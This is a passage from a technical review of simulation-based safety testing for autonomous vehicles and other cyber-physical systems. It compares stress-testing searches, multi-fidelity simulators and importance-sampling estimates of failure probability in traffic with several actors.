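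Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and deep reinforcement learning, giving each 100 rounds of search in three settings with one pedestrian.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 4 meters | 6 meters | 6 meters |
| Distance heuristic | Yes | No | No |
| Steps per run | 50 of 0.1 seconds | 50 of 0.1 seconds | 100 of 0.05 seconds |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Best failure | No failure | No failure |
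| Tree search | Failure found | Best failure | No failure |
| Go-Explore | Failure found, with the worst score | Failure found | Failure found |

Go-Explore was the only solver to find a failure in the hard setting. With a heuristic, it did worse than the other two solvers, and in the medium setting tree search found a more likely failure. Go-Explore is better at finding a failure than at finding the most likely one. The researchers therefore followed each search with a second phase, the backward algorithm, which improved on every failure they had found.

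The hard setting has the same car, pedestrian and five-second duration as the medium one. The only difference is that the solver makes twice as many choices, setting up to 600 numbers per run instead of 300. That was enough to make tree search fail within the same number of rounds. Adding a second pedestrian to the medium setting would also have raised the maximum to 600, but the researchers did not test this.

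Adding actors would also multiply the number of cells that Go-Explore's pool could hold. If it rounded each of the six numbers in a disturbance to one of three values, one pedestrian would give 3⁶ = 729 possible cells at each step, and two would give 531,441. The solver would then have to spread its runs over far more cells, or round so coarsely that very different movements fell into the same cell.

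### Two ships against one

A more recent study, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the effect of another actor. It tested a ship's collision-avoidance system against two other ships controlled by the solver. The system has a deliberate weakness: it responds only to the ship it rates as the greatest threat. It responds by reducing the throttle to half and turning right.

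Sitorus and colleagues trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms, five times each, on 100 traffic situations. On average, the best algorithm caused a collision in 66.8% of the situations, and the other two did so in 65.2% and 51.8%. The best algorithm differs from the second mainly in having a memory of earlier observations. Its lead of 1.6 percentage points is small compared with the variation between training runs, since the version without memory scored anywhere from 58% to 71%.

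An earlier version of the method, with one hostile ship, had found near-collisions but no collisions. Its developers suggested that more ships might stress the system more, and the new result fits that idea. But Sitorus and colleagues also changed the reward and gave the solver more control over the ships' routes, so the improvement may not be due to the second ship alone.

The study also restricted what the ships could do. Earlier solvers steered a ship continuously, which produced erratic pursuits that no real captain would attempt. The study's solver instead chooses up to five intermediate points on each ship's route. The ship can turn by at most 30 degrees at each point and has to keep advancing. The reward favors smooth routes and courses that intercept the ship under test, but it does not measure the probability of the whole trajectory. The search therefore looks for believable collisions,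 which may not be the most likely ones.

The trained solver did not transfer well to a different system. When the researchers changed the avoidance maneuver from a right turn to a left turn, one trained solver's collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. After further training on both versions, the rate reached 55% on each. A low number of failures after a software update may therefore mean only that the solver has not yet adapted to the update. Each of the original training runs took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

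### Does the most likely failure limit the risk?

The upper bound that Koren and colleagues draw from the most likely failure limits the probability of each failing trajectory, but not their combined probability.

Suppose the most likely failing trajectory has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 others have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ each. The bound is correct, since none of the others exceeds 10⁻⁶. Their total probability is

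10⁻⁶ + 10,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.005

or one failure in every 200 runs. A tester who took 10⁻⁶ as the system's failure probability would be wrong by a factor of 5,000. To turn the bound into a limit on the total, the tester would have to multiply it by the number of failing trajectories, which is unknown and may be astronomically large.

This problem gets worse with every actor. For example, adding a bystander who never comes near the car and makes one of three equally likely movements at each of 50 steps doesn't change how often the car fails. But it splits each failing trajectory into 3⁵⁰ versions, so the most likely failure becomes about 7 × 10²³ times less probable. In a crowded scene, the most likely failure can therefore have a tiny probability even if the car fails often.

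For continuous disturbances, the reported likelihoods are probability densities, not probabilities. Lee and colleagues use these densities as a relative measure of likelihood. They report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the failure in which two aircraft cross during the pilot's delay, but this does not mean that the encounter would happen once in 2 × 10¹⁷ flights.

The bound also assumes that the solver has found the true maximum. A solver may instead stop at a *local optimum*, a failure that no small change would make more likely, even though a very different failure is more likely. Tree search with progressive widening approaches the true maximum as the number of runs goes to infinity, but it isn't guaranteed to find it in 2,000 runs. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method is prone to stopping at local optima.

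The easy setting in the Go-Explore study is a useful check because the best possible reward was known. Koren and Kochenderfer designed it so that the average disturbance at every step leads to a collision, which makes that reward zero. After 100 rounds, none of the three solvers was close to zero, even with the distance heuristic.

In a 2019 study, Koren and Kochenderfer divided the possible starting positions and speeds into 32 groups and ran several solvers from the center of each. Tree search found collisions from 21 of the centers, and networks trained separately for each start found them from 30. A general network, trained on the whole range of starts, found collisions from only 25 centers, but its best reward was −98.9, compared with −125.5 for the separately trained networks and −145.8 for tree search. All the solvers had searched from the same 32 points, so tree search and the separately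 trained networks had missed a failure with a higher reward. When the researchers also let the general network start elsewhere within each group, it found collisions in all 32 groups and improved its best reward to −91.7.

A tester can make the result more trustworthy by running different solvers and comparing their best failures. If the failures differ, at least one solver has missed something. Agreement is reassuring, but the solvers may all have stopped at the same local optimum.

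### How many actors have the tests included?

Koren and colleagues present adaptive stress testing as a way to find failures "without reducing scenario complexity". Their examples show that it can let the actors move much more freely.

The crosswalk, aircraft and maritime tests provide much less evidence about the effect of the number of actors, because none has more than three participants, counting the system under test. Koren and colleagues say they chose the simplest representative crosswalk to illustrate the difference between the solvers. They expected the advantage of deep learning to grow with more variables, and going from one pedestrian to two increased the computation it needed by only a quarter. But that result is little evidence of what would happen with twenty, especially if the actors respond to each other as well as to the car.

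The method also needs a good model of every actor it controls. For one pedestrian, this model is a distribution of accelerations, but for a busy junction it must include the probability that one driver brakes given what several others have just done. An error in that probability changes which failure counts as most likely.

All the crosswalk results come from a simulator with simple physics and no camera images, where 800,000 steps take little computing time. In a detailed simulator that needed one second per step, the same search would take more than nine days, and the solver might have to start again after the next software change.

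## Can a simplified simulation guide the search in a full one?

A tester can avoid much of the computation a detailed simulator requires by searching a simplified simulation first and using the results to decide where to search in the full one. A failure counts only if it also happens in the full simulation. This is safer than testing in the simplified simulation alone, because the full simulator can still produce all of its trajectories. But the tester may never search near the failures that the simplified simulation leaves out.

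Some researchers simplify the physics and sensors but keep the same road users, while others keep the physics and reduce the traffic to one other vehicle at a time.

### Working backward from a cheap failure

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first run adaptive stress testing in a *low-fidelity* simulator until the car hits the pedestrian. This simulator takes little compute because its physics and sensing are crude. They then look for the same kind of collision in a *high-fidelity* simulator, which models the car and its sensors closely and takes much more compute. Replaying the same disturbances there may not cause a collision, because a car with better sensors or different brakes might stop in time.

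They therefore use the failure found in the simplified simulation as a demonstration for the solver, which learns from it with the *backward algorithm*. This algorithm also refined the failures found by Go-Explore. Other researchers had devised it to learn Montezuma's Revenge from a single recorded game. It works as follows in the crosswalk scenario.

1. **Transfer the demonstration.** The tester runs the disturbances from the cheap failure in the high-fidelity simulator and records the states they lead to. The run may or may not end in a collision.
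2. **Start near the end.** The solver begins its runs ten steps before the end of the demonstration, when the car and the pedestrian are already close. It chooses the remaining disturbances itself.
3. **Train.** The solver plays a batch of runs from this point and adjusts its neural network toward the choices that earned higher rewards. Its choices are partly random, so it can depart from the demonstration and improve on it.
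4. **Move the start back.** Whenever a batch includes a collision, the next one starts four steps earlier. A 50-step demonstration takes ten such moves to reach the beginning.
5. **Reject spurious failures.** If the solver finds no collision within a set number of rounds, the start moves back anyway, which gives the solver more time to bring one about. After five moves in a row without a collision, the tester discards the demonstration as a product of the crude simulator.

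Starting near the end of the demonstration turns one hard search into a series of easy ones. Suppose a collision requires ten suitable choices in a row, and a random choice is suitable one time in ten. A solver that starts from the beginning and chooses at random needs ten billion runs on average. If the demonstration supplies the first nine choices, the solver needs about ten runs to find the last. It then starts one step earlier and needs about ten more to find the ninth, since it has already found the tenth. Finding all ten takes about a hundred runs. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because the high-fidelity collision may need different choices from those in the demonstration.

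The order also limits the computation used on spurious failures. The earliest runs last only about ten steps, so the tester can often give up on a demonstration that isn't leading to a failure after only a few short runs in the full simulation.

### How much expensive simulation does this save?

Koren and colleagues tested the method on their usual crosswalk, with one pedestrian and a car that starts 45 or 55 meters away. In each case study they made the low-fidelity simulator cruder in a different way:

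- For time discretization, it advanced in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1.
- For dynamics, it rounded every position and speed to one decimal place.
- For the tracker, it left the tracker out, so the car acted directly on each noisy measurement.
- For perception, the usual crosswalk simulator served as the cheap one. The expensive one simulated a laser scanner with 30 beams and the software that builds a map of moving objects from its readings.

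The table gives the number of simulator steps needed to find a failure. In the direct search, the solver worked only in the high-fidelity simulator.

| Difference between the simulators | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps, backward algorithm | High-fidelity steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time discretization | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Dynamics | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
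| Perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm used between 5% and 44% as many steps in the full simulation as the direct search. It also found failures with better rewards in all four cases. But the study gives a single figure for each method, with no range across repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

These figures don't include the steps run in the simplified simulation. For time discretization, the two stages together took 45,360 steps, slightly more than the direct search, so the method saves time there only because a step in the simplified simulation takes less time than a step in the full one. For the tracker, it saves time only if a simplified step takes less than about 23% as long as a full one. For perception, it would have saved time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

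The solver can also keep the neural network it trained in the simplified simulator instead of starting with a new one. This reduced the steps needed in the full simulator to 15,230 for time discretization, 2,840 for dynamics and 2,750 for the tracker. But in other trials the solver found a failure only with a new network. Koren and colleagues suggest that the old network may already have settled on a narrow range of disturbances and stopped exploring. They recommend trying the old network first and switching to a new one if the solver finds no failure.

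They also connected the method to DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the simplified simulator, the solver found a collision in DriveSim in 4,060 steps. These took ten hours, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days, though they did not run one for comparison. The software under test was still the simple driver model from the crosswalk scenario, so the result shows that the search can run on an industrial simulator but gives little indication of how hard it would be to find failures in industrial driving software.

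All five case studies have one pedestrian and one car. They reduce the time needed to run a detailed simulator, which might let a tester simulate more road users, but none of them tests this.

Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in the full simulator may have no close counterpart in the simplified one. A search that always starts from failures in the simplified simulator could be worse at finding these than a direct search of the full one. They consider this acceptable if the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure. It would be a serious flaw if the aim were to estimate the total failure probability, because the estimate could be much too low.

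### Two cars at a time

Researchers can also break a crowded junction into pairs of cars. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, studied the T-junction from an earlier table. The car under test turns left onto a two-lane road, where the other cars have right of way. Each car has 900 possible states, one for each combination of 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes, and a turn signal that is on or off.

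The other drivers follow the same rules as the car under test, so they react to it. At each 0.18-second step, a driver can also depart from those rules.

| Disturbance | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Moderate slowing or speeding up | 0.01 each |
| Strong slowing or speeding up | 0.001 each |
| Switching the turn signal on or off | 0.001 |
| Changing the decision to turn | 0.001 |

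Corso and colleagues chose these numbers by judgment because they had no driving data to fit them to.

With only one other car, the number of joint states is small enough to calculate the probability of failure from each of them. Write v(s) for the probability that a run now in state s will end in a collision. Then

v(s) = 1 if s is a collision

v(s) = 0 if the run has ended without one

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′) otherwise

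The sum runs over the seven disturbances x, and s′ is the state that each one leads to. The calculation uses *dynamic programming*. It starts from the collisions, whose value is known to be 1, and works backward to the states one step before a collision, then to the states before those, and so on. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the values between grid points are approximations.

Suppose that a strong burst of speed from the other driver would make a collision certain, a moderate one would lead to a state with a 5% chance of collision, and anything else would be safe. Then

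v(s) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0015

The solver uses these values to steer the simulation, picking each disturbance with probability p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s). This favors disturbances that are both likely and dangerous. In the example, it picks the strong burst two times in three and the moderate one otherwise. It never picks a disturbance that makes a collision impossible.

If the values were exact, every run from a state with some chance of collision would end in a collision, and the different collisions would appear in their true proportions. This is an advantage over searching for the most likely failure, which may return many versions of the same crash.

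### Putting the pairs back together

For five cars, Corso and colleagues solved four separate problems, each with the car under test and one of the other four. At the speed assumed in the earlier table, this takes about 23 seconds instead of 45,000 years.

They then combined the four answers into an estimate for the whole scene:

v̂(s) = w₀(s) v₀(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s⁽⁴⁾)

The term s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the state that describes the car under test and car i, and vᵢ is the failure probability calculated for that pair. The term v₀ comes from a small neural network that takes all five cars as input. A second network sets the weights, which add up to 1 and change with the state. For example, the weight on a car's pair can be close to 1 when that car is about to reach the junction and the others have passed.

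Both networks learn from runs of the full five-car simulation. The current estimate steers these runs toward collisions, and a correction accounts for them having more collisions than ordinary traffic.

The next table shows the fraction of simulated runs that ended in a collision. The totals of two and five include the car under test. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts probability toward the disturbances that have caused failures.

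| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.008 | 0.0011 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
| Dynamic programming (with combined pairs for five cars) | 0.167 | 0.222 |

The Monte Carlo figures estimate how often the car crashes under the disturbance model. The figures in the last row measure how often the search finds a failure, so 0.222 does not mean that the car crashes in 22% of encounters. With two cars, the search produced about 20 times as many failures per run as Monte Carlo simulation, and with five cars, about 200 times as many. Making all disturbances equally likely also produced many collisions with five cars, but those collisions depended on much less probable behavior.

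These rates don't include the computing time spent solving the pairs and training the networks. The whole method worked well at this junction, but Corso and colleagues did not test a network that learned about all five cars without help from the pairs, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the pairs.

In one of the failures it found, the car under test is waiting to turn left while other cars pass. The last car approaching from the left signals a turn but drives straight on. The car under test wrongly predicts from the signal that the other car will turn off, pulls out too early and is hit. As described, the error involves only two cars, so simulating just a pair would not hide this failure.

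### What the pairs leave out

A collision that depends on two other cars is harder for this method to find, such as when the first car hides the second or makes it swerve. Each pair on its own may be safe, so v₁ to v₄ are all close to zero, and so is their weighted average. Only the network that takes all five cars as input can then raise the estimate. It has to learn about the danger from full simulations where it has already occurred, and the current estimate may be directing those simulations away from it.

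A weighted average can also be too low when the dangers are separate. If each of four cars independently has a 10% chance of hitting the car under test, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A weighted average of the four pairs can't exceed 10%, so the fifth term again has to supply the rest. An average that is too low harms the search less than it harms an estimate of risk, because the solver only has to rank disturbances by danger.

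Corso and colleagues allow only one car to be disturbed at each step, which reduces the number of options from 2,401 joint disturbances to 4 × 7 = 28. They acknowledge that this also reduces the complexity of the failures the solver can find.

Two drivers can still misbehave 0.18 seconds apart, which is often close enough to simultaneous. But they can't both brake hard throughout the same second, because each step can disturb only one driver. If all four drivers instead drew their disturbances independently from the table, two or more would be disturbed together in about one step in 300. That would happen in roughly one seven-second run in eight. It could be more common in real traffic, since drivers often brake for the same reason.

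The method therefore starts with a simulation of five cars but reintroduces a restriction on what they can do together. Trajectories with simultaneous disturbances lie outside the set S used earlier, however well the networks learn.

### Switching between simulators during the search

The backward algorithm uses the simplified simulator first and the full one afterwards. Later methods switch back and forth between the two. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) passes information in both directions, so results from the full simulator can also correct what the solver learned in the simplified one. *SAVME* (2023) learns what level of detail to use by looking for good simulator settings while it searches for failures.

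Several newer methods use *Bayesian optimization*. The solver fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions, and how uncertain they are for untried scenarios, to choose the next run. When several simulators are available, the solver also has to choose which one is worth the computing time.

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Waymo researchers Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), models the result of a simplified simulation as the result of the full one plus an error. The method chooses the run that most reduces the model's uncertainty for the computation it requires. The researchers tested it on 44,911 short recorded drives, each with 32 simulated continuations, and looked for the 1% that came closest to a collision. A full evaluation used all 32 continuations, while a simplified one used five.

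They trained the model with a budget equal to 50 full evaluations, then used it to choose about 2,250 drives for full evaluation. These included 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 39% when the model had learned only from full evaluations.

Sinha and colleagues mention that a simulation also needs less computation if its traffic does not react to the car, but their experiment doesn't test this. Five continuations are a smaller sample from the same simulator, so their errors are mostly random and tend to average out. Traffic that never reacts produces errors in a consistent direction, such as the false rear-end collisions described earlier, and more runs will not remove them.

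*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 conference paper by Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, varies how many times per simulated second the simulator updates the scene. Its search estimates how much a lower rate would change the result and uses the lowest rate that keeps the change acceptably small. This improved cost-effectiveness by up to 16.8% over a search at the highest rate. The scenarios can have up to 40 other vehicles, far more than most tests in this field. The driving software was a simple neural network supplied with the simulator.

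In preliminary tests, Osikowicz and colleagues found that the standard version of the method relied too heavily on lower-rate runs, especially early on, and settled on misleading solutions. They therefore do a fixed fraction of runs at the highest rate, regardless of the model's output.

### Do the two simulators fail in the same scenarios?

All of these methods work only if the simplified simulator gives useful information about failures in the full one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SimFusion* by running 592 scenarios in both a simplified and a full simulator. They used two driving systems: Autoware Mini, which has been deployed on an experimental car, and FrenetiX, the path planner from the EVITA experiments.

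The simplified and full simulators produced the same result, failure or no failure, in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all the agreement was on safe scenarios. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten of the 592. When they disagreed, the simplified simulator missed a failure more often than it produced a false one.

SimFusion uses the simplified simulator mainly to save time on safe scenarios. It trains a classifier on scenarios that have run in both simulators to predict, from a new scenario's settings, whether the two will agree. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs in the simplified simulator. Otherwise it runs in the full one. A genetic algorithm then uses the results to produce new scenarios.

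The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those that also occurred in the full simulator. All searches for the same scenario had the same time limit.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change among two to four vehicles (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 44 |

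On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the full simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours, which the researchers spread over six searches. Including this time raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

Faster runs explain only part of the improvement. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the search that used only the full simulator, 305 against 320, but a larger share of them failed. The classifier also explains only part of it. Sorokin and colleagues tested a version that chose between the simulators at random, and SimFusion's advantage over it was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that implies about 36 failures with random choices, compared with 16 for the full simulator alone. By these figures, most of the improvement came from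 simply using both simulators, though Sorokin and colleagues credit the learned predictions. It is unclear why using both helps so much.

The cut-in result shows the risk of searching with the simplified simulator alone. Six such searches, each with about 600 runs, found no failures that the full simulator confirmed, although the other methods found hundreds of such failures.

SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that SimFusion had never run in the full simulator because they had passed in the simplified one. When they ran this sample in the full simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed. The scenarios came from a search for danger, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. They show that a pass in the simplified simulator is weak evidence, even when a trained classifier predicts that the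 two simulators will agree.

### When does the guide mislead?

A simplified simulation can waste time by pointing to failures that don't occur in the full one, but the tester discovers these errors by running the scenarios in the full simulation. It is more serious if the simplified simulation makes a dangerous scenario look safe, because the tester may then never run that scenario in the full one.

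Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, try to limit both errors by measuring how closely the cheap results follow the expensive ones. To judge a new scenario, they look at similar ones and calculate

estimated severity = average of (r − βc) over n scenarios + average of βc over k others

Here c is the severity of the outcome in the simplified simulation, and r is the severity in the full one, as predicted by a model trained on the few full tests run so far. β is larger when c and r rise and fall together. Suppose the n scenarios have an average r of 0.4 and an average c of 0.2, while the k others have an average c of 0.3. If β is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.45, because the extra simplified results suggest that this kind of scenario is worse than the first n implied. If the simplified results are unrelated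 to the full ones, β is zero and the estimate stays at 0.4.

The benefit depended on how closely the two systems matched. One test looked for errors in detecting vehicles, using real street images and a computer-generated copy of them. The correlation between the two was about 0.5, and using the computer-generated images raised the share of selected scenes that were failures from 14% to 24%. In another test, the software's decisions affected what happened next in the full driving simulation but not in the simplified one, which played back a recording. The correlation among failures was only about 0.15, and the playback helped very little.

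This result is discouraging for using unreactive simulations as a guide to reactive ones, although it comes from a single dataset and one measure of danger. It is also unsurprising, since a playback can't contain failures that the car's own decisions set off.

The correction prevents a poor guide from distorting the estimates, but it doesn't help find failures that the guide misses. Neither do the detailed runs that Osikowicz and colleagues force their solver to make, because the model still determines the scenario and only the level of detail is forced. To find those failures, a tester has to run some full simulations in scenarios chosen without the guide.

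Checking for failures that the guide misses can use up many of the full-simulation runs that the guide makes unnecessary. Suppose a tester can run the full simulation 1,000 times and reserves 100 of those runs for scenarios drawn at random from the disturbance model. If none of the 100 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate under the 3/n rule is still about 3%. Both the 900 guided runs and the 100 random ones would probably miss a rare failure that the guide does not point to.

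## How is the probability of failure estimated in traffic with many vehicles?

A guided search produces far more failures than ordinary traffic would, so dividing the number of failures by the number of runs would overestimate the probability of failure. The tester has to correct for how strongly the search favored dangerous behavior. Importance sampling, the usual method for estimating the probability of rare events, makes this correction. But the correction becomes unstable as the number of drivers grows, and researchers have spent much of their effort on keeping it stable.

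### Drawing rare events more often than they occur

Let p(τ) be the probability that the disturbance model gives to a trajectory τ, and let f(τ) be 1 if the trajectory ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

P(F) = Σ p(τ) f(τ)

Now suppose the tester draws trajectories from a different distribution q, called the *proposal*, in which dangerous trajectories are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

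P(F) = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) / q(τ)] × f(τ)

This is the average value of [p(τ) / q(τ)] × f(τ) when τ comes from q. The tester can therefore run n simulations with the proposal and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × [w(τ₁) f(τ₁) + … + w(τₙ) f(τₙ)], where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

The weight w is also called the *likelihood ratio*. If the proposal makes a trajectory a thousand times more common, that trajectory counts for a thousandth as much.

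Suppose that a driver on a crossing road runs a red light in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the car under test hits one in five of these drivers. The failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating it to within 20% by Monte Carlo simulation takes about 4.8 million simulations. If the tester instead makes the driver run the light in half of all simulations, each simulation in which this happens has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 1,000 simulations, about 500 include a driver who runs the light, and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the failure probability calculated above. This method needs about 860 simulations for the same accuracy.

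The best proposal would draw only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal P(F), and a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know P(F) to construct this proposal, so practical methods try to approximate the proposal instead.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, only if the proposal gives some probability to every failing trajectory that the disturbance model allows. If the proposal rules out a failure, as a simplified scenario can, the estimate omits that failure no matter how many runs the tester makes.

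The method works well with few variables. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied it to a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. Only the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway varied, and there were no other aircraft. Moss and colleagues note that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks of safety validation, because it produces a set of failures from which the tester can pick the most likely.

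### Why do many drivers make the estimate unstable?

In traffic, each driver makes a choice at every time step. If the drivers choose independently given the current state, the weight is a product with one factor for each driver m at each step t:

w(τ) = product over all t and m of p(xₜₘ | sₜ) / q(xₜₘ | sₜ)

Suppose each driver brakes unexpectedly with a probability of 1% per step, and the tester doubles this to 2%. The weight is multiplied by 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 whenever a driver brakes and by 0.99 / 0.98 = 1.01 whenever one does not. The weight always averages 1, but its variance is about 1.0051ᴺ − 1, where N is the number of choices in the run.

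| Drivers | Steps | Choices | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 690 million |

In a typical run from the last row, drivers brake unexpectedly about 80 times and the weight is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The average weight can still be 1 because a few extremely unusual runs have enormous weights, but the tester will almost certainly never draw one, so an estimate based on a few thousand runs will usually be far too low. If a crash depends on only one of the twenty drivers, changing the behavior of the other nineteen only adds this noise.

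The doubling in this example is mild. To see many crashes, a tester often has to change the probabilities much more, which makes each factor more variable.

### A complete driving system among five other cars

One way to shorten the product is to make all the choices at the start of the run. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did this in their 2018 conference paper, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, which used a simulated two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The car under test shared the road with five others. In the main experiment, a neural network drove the car using images rendered by the simulator, so the test covered perception as well as planning.

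The solver chose the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds. The researchers had trained a neural network to imitate human drivers, and this network drove the other five cars. The solver also chose 404 numbers in the network. The problem had about 500 dimensions, regardless of the run's length. But the five cars shared the same 404 numbers, so the solver could make them all more aggressive but could not make one driver more aggressive at one moment.

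O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a good proposal, repeatedly shifting it toward the most dangerous 1% of runs in each batch. Even with the choices made in advance, they had to restrict the search to keep the weights numerically stable and the driving realistic. The solver could shift the average of each of the 404 numbers by at most 0.01.

The proposal it learned boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events per run as Monte Carlo simulation. An event counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold, so the counts included near misses as well as crashes.

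The improvement was greatest for the rarest events. The table compares each method's estimates from 100,000 runs on a simpler driving system without cameras.

| Type of event | Importance sampling | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 20 ± 9 per million runs | 20 ± 14 per million runs |
| Most common | 1,640 ± 140 per million runs | 1,850 ± 136 per million runs |

For the most common events, importance sampling was no more precise than Monte Carlo simulation. The table also leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal, which for this system took 100 rounds of 5,000. Had the researchers used all 600,000 runs for Monte Carlo simulation, the uncertainty for the rarest events would have been about 5 per million, smaller than the 9 per million they got with importance sampling. For the camera-based system, learning took only 20,000 runs, so importance sampling was probably more efficient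 even with those included. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that work better in many dimensions to future work.

### Choosing disturbances for each situation

A tester can change behavior during the run by letting the proposal depend on the current state. A pedestrian can then walk normally while the car is far away and change course only when the car gets close. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network that takes the state and returns the center and spread of the distribution for the next disturbance. The network only has to learn a distribution for one step at a time, rather than one over whole trajectories.

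Training the network involves keeping a set of trajectories and repeatedly proposing replacements drawn from the network. A replacement with a higher weight always takes the old trajectory's place. One with a lower weight does so with a probability equal to the ratio of its weight to the old one's. During training, the weights also give partial credit to runs that come close to failing. The set gradually resembles the true distribution of failures more closely, and the network learns to imitate it.

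Delecki and colleagues compared the method with others on four problems whose failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. They took the true probabilities from ten million Monte Carlo runs. The table gives the average error of estimates based on 50,000 runs.

| Problem | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pendulum upright | 81% | 53% | 6% |
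| Car and one pedestrian | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Two aircraft avoiding each other | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The F-16 problem has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers in total, so the method can handle long runs. But none of the problems has more than one other actor, so the results do not show whether the method can handle traffic with many vehicles.

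In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), Lipkis and Agogino of NASA start from failures that adaptive stress testing has already found. They aim to estimate the probability of a whole group of similar failures instead of reporting one failing trajectory. At each step of a new run, their method draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and, with some probability, adds the disturbance from the same step of the known failure. The runs scatter around the known failure, and weighting them gives an estimate of the probability of failing in roughly that way.

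If stress testing has found several different failures, the tester picks one at random at the start of each run and stays with it, because switching between them at each step could cancel their effects. For example, a gust that pushes an aircraft left and one that pushes it right are both dangerous, but alternating between them may leave it on course.

Drawing some disturbances from the original model limits how much the weight can grow at each step. If half of them come from it, no step can multiply the weight by more than 2. Over 100 steps, however, the limit is about 10³⁰, so this gives little protection in long runs. Lipkis and Agogino warn that the estimate tends to be too low, because the proposal may concentrate too narrowly on one kind of failure. They suggest also using ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, since even a set of runs without failures gives an upper bound on the probability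 of failure. They mention multi-agent systems as a reason for the work, but their experiment has a single aircraft landing in gusty wind.

### Changing one vehicle at a time

In 2021, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues proposed a method for heavy traffic. It leaves nearly all drivers' behavior unchanged and alters one vehicle's behavior at moments when that vehicle could cause a crash. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

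1. **Build natural traffic.** Using recorded driving, the researchers model how likely a driver is to make each maneuver in each situation. Recordings contain few crashes, so they add human error. At each step, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the frequency of these errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real statistics. They call the result a *naturalistic driving environment*.
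2. **Score each vehicle.** For every maneuver a vehicle could make next, they multiply its natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The sum over all maneuvers is the vehicle's *criticality*.
3. **Choose one vehicle.** If every vehicle scores zero, they all drive naturally. Otherwise the solver selects the one with the highest score.
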